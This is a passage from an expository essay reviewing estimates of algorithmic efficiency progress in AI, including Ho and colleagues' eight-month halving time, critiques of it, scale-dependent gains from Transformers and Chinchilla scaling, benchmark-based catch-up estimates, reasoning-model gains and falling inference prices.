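Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a LessWrong discussion that simulated play should still count when people compare AI with human learning. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which played about 40 million games against itself. He would still consider that number an important fact about how the system learns even if later work showed that it needed only 100 games with an external simulator and could have played the rest "in its head". He adds that a person isn't paying attention to their surroundings while replaying a memory, so the replay takes the place of new experience.

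Counting simulated steps as well as real ones can reverse the result. EfficientZero V2 trains on 256 stored positions for every real step, and each search simulates 16 steps. If the program repeated the search for every stored position it used, its 100,000 real steps would come with about 400 million simulated ones, eight times the number of real steps DQN took. Byrnes accepts that real steps are the right measure when compute is plentiful and data are scarce, as is often the case in robotics. The evidence for large savings in real steps is strong, at least in simulators, but agents have often achieved those savings by doing much more computation on each sample.

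## Language-model pretraining from 2012 to 2023: the estimate of a halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance halved every eight months, a rate that is now widely used. Like Erdil and Besiroglu in their work on image classifiers, they collected published results and fitted a formula that separates the effect of scale from the effect of the date, rather than training old and new models side by side.

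The results are losses on three standard texts. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection. Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they tested themselves. For 231 of the models, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which are all the formula requires. The main analysis included at most three models from any paper, so that many near-identical models from one paper wouldn't each count as independent evidence.

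### Effective parameters and effective data

The starting point is the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. Ho and colleagues replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens, respectively. If a is positive, a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015. The formula leaves out E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably. Including E made little difference to the result.

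Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b, the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, their product doubles three times in 24 months. Effective compute therefore doubles every eight months, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves in the same time.

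Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula. For each version they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred version accounts for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results and gives a halving time of 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler method of finding later models that match a particular earlier one. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, Gopher every 6.9 months, and Megatron-LM, a model from 2019, every 14.9 months. They preferred the formula because these figures rest on few models and differ by up to a factor of 2.5.

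Applying the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, a figure that many later discussions repeat. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data, and they warn that recent inventions may do little for very small models. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to this growth in scale and 5–40% to better algorithms.

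### Why the published intervals differ

The study's first version gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and the version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings gives 2 to 22 months. The two intervals cover different kinds of uncertainty.

Ho and colleagues calculated the narrower interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months, by refitting their preferred formula to resampled versions of the data. This assumes that the formula is right. In the conference version, they pooled the estimates from all the formulas in their final comparison, which gave a median halving time of 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5. The wider interval therefore includes some of the uncertainty about how compute, data and time are related.

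In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho puts the wider interval down to updated data. That may have contributed, but pooling probably matters more. In the first version, pooling just the ten best formulas had already widened the range to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. In the conference version, the preferred formula alone still gives a fairly narrow 3.3 to 11.3 months, around a median of 6.1. (The conference abstract calls the 2-to-22-month range a 90% interval, while the paper's text labels the pooled range as 95%.)

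At the central estimate of a halving every eight months, a tenfold gain takes 2.2 years. The narrower interval gives 1.4 to 3.9 years, and the wider one gives anything from under seven months to six years. Both are compatible with "tenfold every few years", but the wider interval is a weak test of that claim because it covers such different rates.

### What the fit can show about data

The formula has separate rates for parameters and data, so it might seem to measure sample efficiency too. The central estimates in the first version suggest that almost all the progress came from data, with effective data growing about 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, while effective parameters take nearly 12 years to double.

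But neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher rate for parameters went with a lower rate for data, and sometimes one was negative. Their sum was much more stable. This is probably because larger models were usually trained on larger datasets, so attributing more of the gain to one rate and less to the other doesn't make the formula's predictions worse. Ho says in his essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters instead.

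The estimate also doesn't separate improvements in how models learn from improvements in the text they are trained on. If a developer replaces messy web pages with carefully chosen ones and reaches the same loss with half the tokens, effective data doubles, even if the model learns exactly as before. The eight-month halving time for compute therefore includes some unknown effect of data quality, and it doesn't show that language models came to need less text.

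### When better developers use less data

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is implausible, and that the error can make the measured rate too high or too low.

Suppose two developers publish models in the same year with the same loss, but one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other, using better methods, needed only 50 billion. Under a formula that assumes equal methods, doubling the data would appear to have achieved nothing. Too little of the following decade's improvement would then be attributed to the growth of datasets, and too much to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods instead tend to use the most data, some of the gains from their skill will be attributed to data, and the formula will underestimate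 progress.

Whitfill gives reasons why the correlation could be positive or negative. A company with strong data engineering probably also has good algorithms, which would make the correlation positive. But a company whose methods are far ahead can release the leading model without collecting more text, which would make it negative.

Whitfill's evidence for overestimation is the exponent β, which measures how quickly loss falls as data grow. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, and so avoid this bias, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so a first-pass correction would make progress nine times slower. If this applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years and a tenfold gain would take twenty years.

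That correction is rough, as Whitfill says, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the steeper and flatter published scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Leaving out E could also explain the gap, since a formula for the whole loss will have a smaller exponent than one for the part that training can remove, but Ho and colleagues found very similar exponents when they included E.

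To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill generated artificial results from the real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit gave 93% a year when skill and data had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but the simulation shows that a moderate correlation can double the measured rate or cut it to about a third.

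In his published response, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agrees that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. He still thinks that efficiency improves several times over each year, because different approaches all give estimates of that order. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, since most of the other estimates also rely on published results and are open to the same bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher chooses both the method and the amount of compute.

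### Removing inventions one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to work out which inventions could add up to a 22,000× improvement. They first used ablation, which means removing one component from a modern system and measuring how much worse it gets.

They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the network relate each token directly to the others in a passage. For each component, they measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 when it used the older alternative. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the new method's improvement.

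| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalising before each operation | Normalising afterwards | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |

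None of the gains reaches 2×. The components also achieve less together than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, word-order encoding, normalisation and schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one. When they compared the modern Transformer with the type of network that preceded it, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×.

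They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component can therefore lower efficiency by more than the component raised it when it was introduced. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Their main figures compare curves fitted to many training runs, but when they compared individual runs, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, much closer to the predicted 3.55 times.

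Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a smaller shortfall when they combined three improvements in a model with about 50 million parameters. The gains measured separately multiply to 3.65×, and the combined gain was 3.48×. Inventions may interfere with one another less when they affect different parts of the computation, but two small studies are too little evidence to be sure.

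Some inventions are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for these from other studies. Mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of a network's many sub-networks, might give a 2× gain. Better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, might give 1.6×, and better datasets up to 3×. Multiplying these gains by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×. A 76-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would mean a tenfold improvement about every six years.

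### An advantage that grows with compute

The ablations measured efficiency at a single, very low level of performance. A loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. If some inventions help large models more than small ones, a test at this level will miss most of their effect.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained modern Transformers, retro Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. All of them trained on text from the same web dataset.

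For each family they fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute C, after subtracting an estimated 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

| Model family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

A larger α means each increase in compute reduces the loss by more. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the inventions that distinguish them save roughly the same percentage of compute at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. When a Transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep matching its loss, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold.

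In the paper, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the minimum), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the minimum). The same invention therefore gives a larger efficiency gain at the higher level of performance. An efficiency gain that grows with the amount of compute is called scale-dependent.

Other estimates of the Transformer's contribution vary widely. Sanderson and colleagues used the original translation results from 2017, in which the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and matched or beat a system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a saving of over 20×. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a saving of about 50×. The second comparison favours the Transformer because the other system was an ensemble of several networks. Gundlach and colleagues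 estimate a saving of about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives the Transformer a much smaller advantage of 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×, for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP the figure is 6.6×, so in their fit the advantage barely depends on scale. They assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage and that every type of network has the same exponents. If the LSTM's exponent really is lower, the Transformer's growing advantage has to be captured by other terms in the formula, and some of it may be counted in the yearly rate of progress.

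Sanderson and colleagues also tested directly whether the benefit of an invention depends on scale, using models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They had already sorted inventions into those that should help at any scale and those that should help mainly at large scale.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *Expected to help at any scale* | | |
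| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| *Expected to help mainly at large scale* | | |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two changes made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged. This fits the prediction, but neither change produced a training gain in models of up to 110 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that they would at larger scales. The supposedly scale-independent gains also shrank as the model grew. The experiment covered only two model sizes, and training stopped long before the models had finished improving, so the results give modest support to scale dependence and little evidence of how strong it is.

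### The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's

Gundlach and colleagues identify a second scale-dependent gain, from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left some out, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

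At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. The difference between the recipes grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the saving, which gives these values:

| Training compute | Saving from Chinchilla's recipe |
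|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |

Kaplan and colleagues worked at scales where their recipe was nearly optimal, so they had little chance of noticing the problem. Switching away from the recipe saved compute only if developers had been following it, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM used 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, which is close to Kaplan's advice. Epoch AI estimates that the switch was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress at the average rate.

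The formula uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from 3.7× to about 2.4×.

### Adding up to 3,360×

To compare their results with the 22,000× figure, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget they give for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360×.

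| Source of the gain | Factor | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a retro Transformer with Kaplan's recipe | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are in log terms because the factors multiply. The first two factors multiply to about 1,300×, and ln(1,300)/ln(3,360) is 0.88, so they account for 88% of the total. The remaining 2.6× includes the assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts designs. Using the corrected constants for Chinchilla's recipe would shift some of the gain from the second row to the first, but wouldn't change the total.

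Gundlach and colleagues compare 3,360× with Ho and colleagues' 22,000× and find a remaining gap of 6.5×. They suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents could explain it. But the 3,360× covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000× covers only 2014 to 2023. Halving every eight months for the full eleven years would give about 93,000×, which makes the gap about 28×.

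The gap also depends on the chosen scale. If the fitted curves still held at 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of the largest models in 2023, the total would be roughly 30,000×. An earlier version of the paper went up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and MIT FutureTech, the group behind it, reported then that the two scale-dependent changes made up 91% of the gain. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at perhaps 20×, which is less than the 32× that hardware would gain in ten years under Moore's law.

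A gain of 3,360× in eleven years is about 2.1× a year, or tenfold in a little over three years. This is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but still fits "tenfold every few years". Unlike that estimate, the 3,360× figure describes developers whose budgets kept growing. Someone who had trained models of the same small size throughout would have gained far less.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

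A single invention can produce a smooth yearly trend if its advantage grows with compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers discover method B in year 0 and never improve it. In that year, the older method A would need four times as much compute as B for the same result. Developers quadruple their compute every year, and each quadrupling doubles B's advantage, so the advantage doubles every year.

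| Year | Compute used with B | Compute A would need | Apparent gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4× |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 8× |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 16× |
| 3 | 64 | 2,048 | 32× |

Compared with A, efficiency doubles every year, even though the result that took one unit of compute in year 0 still takes one unit in year 3. A developer whose budget stayed at one unit would have seen no progress after the first year. If researchers used year 0's version of B as the baseline, they would measure a gain of 1× every year.

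Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with their fitted curves. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further does nothing until compute grows. The paper says Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual assumption of a single efficiency factor is wrong. "Conclusively" seems too strong for results from such small models, although the assumption clearly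 fails within the range they tested. How much this failure matters for future progress depends partly on whether compute keeps growing.

Ho and colleagues had tested three formulas that allowed for different kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time. These predicted the performance of models left out of the fitting almost as well as the preferred formula did, accounting for 88–91% of the variation. The published results are therefore about equally consistent with many inventions that each help at every scale and with a few that help more as compute budgets grow. Compute rose with publication date, so historical data alone are unlikely to show which explanation is right.

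### Limits of experiments on small models

The experiments avoid Whitfill's selection problem, but they depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 3,360× figure applies to a budget about 100,000 times larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative fits diverged widely when extrapolated by a factor of only 300.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total of 3,360× depends on the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's. They made the difference 25% larger or smaller while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total then ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every case, so the conclusion that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the total itself.

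The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each family separately and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse. They also dropped a standard technique against overfitting after it raised the loss of a test model from 5.9 to 6.5. But they acknowledge that a more thorough search could find settings under which LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. Similarly, researchers long thought that one rule for updating parameters, stochastic gradient descent, was inherently worse for Transformers than another, Adam, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

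Training the models on passages of only 128 tokens may also have favoured the LSTM. Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may be better suited than recurrent networks to long passages.

Evidence from other studies on the central finding is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but also work that found little change in exponents across designs. Their exponent for the modern Transformer, 0.093, agrees with a careful replication that found 0.092 to 0.106, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different tokeniser.

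Ho finds the argument for scale dependence fairly persuasive, but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. Writing about an earlier version of the results, he calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic, and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. He also notes that the experiments didn't measure gains from better data, which he suspects are a large part of the total. Larger experiments may be feasible, since the final runs took three days on eight V100s, an older type of graphics processor. Repeating them with a thousand times as much compute per model would cut the extrapolation from five orders of magnitude to two.

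## Compute needed for a fixed benchmark score since 2023

Loss on ordinary text reflects only part of the improvement in language models since 2023, because post-training can greatly raise test scores without making a model better at predicting Wikipedia. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Tracking only loss would miss most of o1's improvement. Researchers have therefore turned to benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers.

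Efficiency gains can sometimes be measured directly on a single benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The scores of other GPT models show how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement, which implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. But most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because old models score close to zero on the hard ones and new models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Comparisons over longer periods therefore need several benchmarks.

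### Joining 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their method relies on overlap. If models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one, B's two results link A to C even though A and C never took the same test. The formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

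C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A fitting program adjusts all the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

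The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and Ho, Denain and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI regularly updates a version in different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

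The index by itself measures capability, so getting a compute saving from it takes a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences in capability between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

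With k known, b can be calculated for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln(F) lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed fell roughly sixfold a year, or tenfold in about 15 months. This is about twice the yearly factor implied by the eight-month halving time for pretraining.

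The result depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k means that extra compute does little for capability, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no good reason to exclude it. Their overall range is therefore 1× to 50× a year, from no progress to a tenfold gain every seven months, and much of that uncertainty comes from twelve models from one company.

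Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gives a slower rate of 2.7× a year, with an interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. This estimate uses far more data, but it probably makes k too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assume that k stays the same over time, which they didn't have enough data to check. If savings grow with scale, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest, k will have risen.

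Reducing a model to one number also hides differences between companies' models. Anthropic's Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and lower on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The formula still predicts scores well on the benchmarks that many models have taken.

### Catching up with an earlier model

In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published an estimate of much faster progress. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that an earlier model has already reached. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.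 At the time, the index was an average of ten benchmarks.

Scher set thresholds every five points on the index. For each threshold, he kept the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates.

For the threshold of 40 points, 22 models qualified. The first came out on 20 January 2025, and five more set new lows in compute, the last on 10 September. The fitted line shows the compute needed falling by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, or about 16.5-fold. The six models span less than eight months, during which the line falls about sixfold, so the yearly figure assumes that the same pace would have continued.

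Other thresholds gave very different results:

| Threshold | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median over all thresholds is 16× a year, or tenfold in ten months. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, and got 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Without the threshold of 45, the same weights give about 25×. The trend line for that threshold begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less. Like the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5, this is mostly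 a difference between companies, so the median is the safer estimate.

Scher also compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba, which removes differences between companies. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher after training with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. But the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the tests, and Scher estimates that running them cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

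### Objections to the catch-up estimate

The lines are based on very few models. When Scher removed one model at a time from the 40-point line and recalculated the record holders, the rate ranged from 8.5× to almost 17,000× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried a similar method to check their own result. They found rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×, and considered the method unreliable. Scher replies that their preferred method has the same shortage of data, since it estimates k from only twelve models.

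One critic argued that most of the result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that used a lot of compute and inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought that a reliable method wouldn't give such different answers at neighbouring thresholds. Scher agreed that no particular figure deserves much confidence, but pointed out that most of the results were well above the 3× a year he had previously believed. This is a reasonable argument for a rate above 3× a year, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10× and 60×.

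Many leading models are missing because their developers don't publish enough to estimate their training compute. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. If it did, some lines should start lower and fall less steeply. Their absence can also hide progress, because a later record set by an efficient closed model won't appear either. The critic expected the missing models to make the measured rate too low on balance.

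A further objection concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, although including them only lowered their estimate from 6× to 5× a year. Scher kept them, because a developer who is catching up can normally use existing models. Including distilled models is right for predicting how soon other companies will match a leading model, but not for working out how much compute the leader could have saved, since the leader had no stronger model to learn from.

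Later developers can also train for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. The Intelligence Index includes tasks in which a model has to use software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models for this in 2023, so part of the measured gain comes from developers training for different tasks. Scher accepts the problem but argues that people care more about the tasks models do now than about the ones they did two years ago.

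Allowing for all this and for earlier studies, Scher estimates 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic expected true catch-up progress to be slower than the measured rate but agreed that 3× was too low. They made similar forecasts for the compute needed to score 65 on the index, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall in the following year and the critic a 13-fold fall.

### The gain from reasoning models

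Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much of the recent improvement came from reasoning. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They divided this by GPT-4o's actual pretraining compute to get the "compute-equivalent gain", which was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

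They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems and with Claude models. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models in these comparisons probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were based on, so a small amount of extra training produced a large gain.

Part of the gain, though, comes from using more compute to answer each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the new training from the effect of longer thinking. They found that each contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, an equal split of a 10× gain would be about 3.2× from each. Extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

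The estimate could be too high or too low. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and they had few data points. They also fitted their curve to GPT models whose training methods had improved over time. Those improvements make extra compute look more effective than it was, so the method underestimates the gain from reasoning.

Reasoning also helps more on some tasks than on others. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed no improvement, while scores on most of the rest rose by more than five percentage points. Scores rose sharply in competition maths but barely changed on a creative writing benchmark. Ho and Berg suggest that a clear right answer makes it easier to train a model by reinforcement learning. Most benchmarks consist of questions with clear right answers, so they probably exaggerate how much reasoning helps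 with everyday work.

A one-time gain of 10× from a change in method can make the yearly rate look unusually high in any period that includes it. Reasoning also makes later studies harder. Scher's compute figures generally leave out post-training, which he thinks used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in his data. Developers used much more for some newer models, such as Grok 4, and counting only pretraining compute would make these models look too efficient.

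### Why falling prices are a different measure

The price of running an AI model can fall without any improvement in training methods, although people often cite falling prices as evidence of such improvement. The price depends on how many operations the model does per token, how many tokens it writes, what the hardware costs and how much profit the provider takes. A developer can use more compute to train a small model for longer, because a small model is cheaper to run, and the price would then fall even though training compute had gone up.

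Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can use so many tokens that each answer is expensive. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell.

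| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | too few models |

The last column is Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress in running models. Any company can offer an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, so competition should keep profits on it low. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware by assuming that the cost of the same computation falls by 30% a year. The title of the source they cite refers instead to a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a slightly smaller change. Using that figure would raise their estimate from about 3× to about 3.6×.

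The choice of models affects the result more. Among all open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year before any adjustment for hardware. Prices also fell much faster for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores (31-fold a year) than for the lowest (1.7-fold).

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Scher treats their results as a small reason to lower his estimate, although prices and training compute aren't directly comparable.

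### Longer tasks are not evidence of efficiency

The best-known measure of rising capability since 2023 is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts take to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it might need only a few minutes for each.

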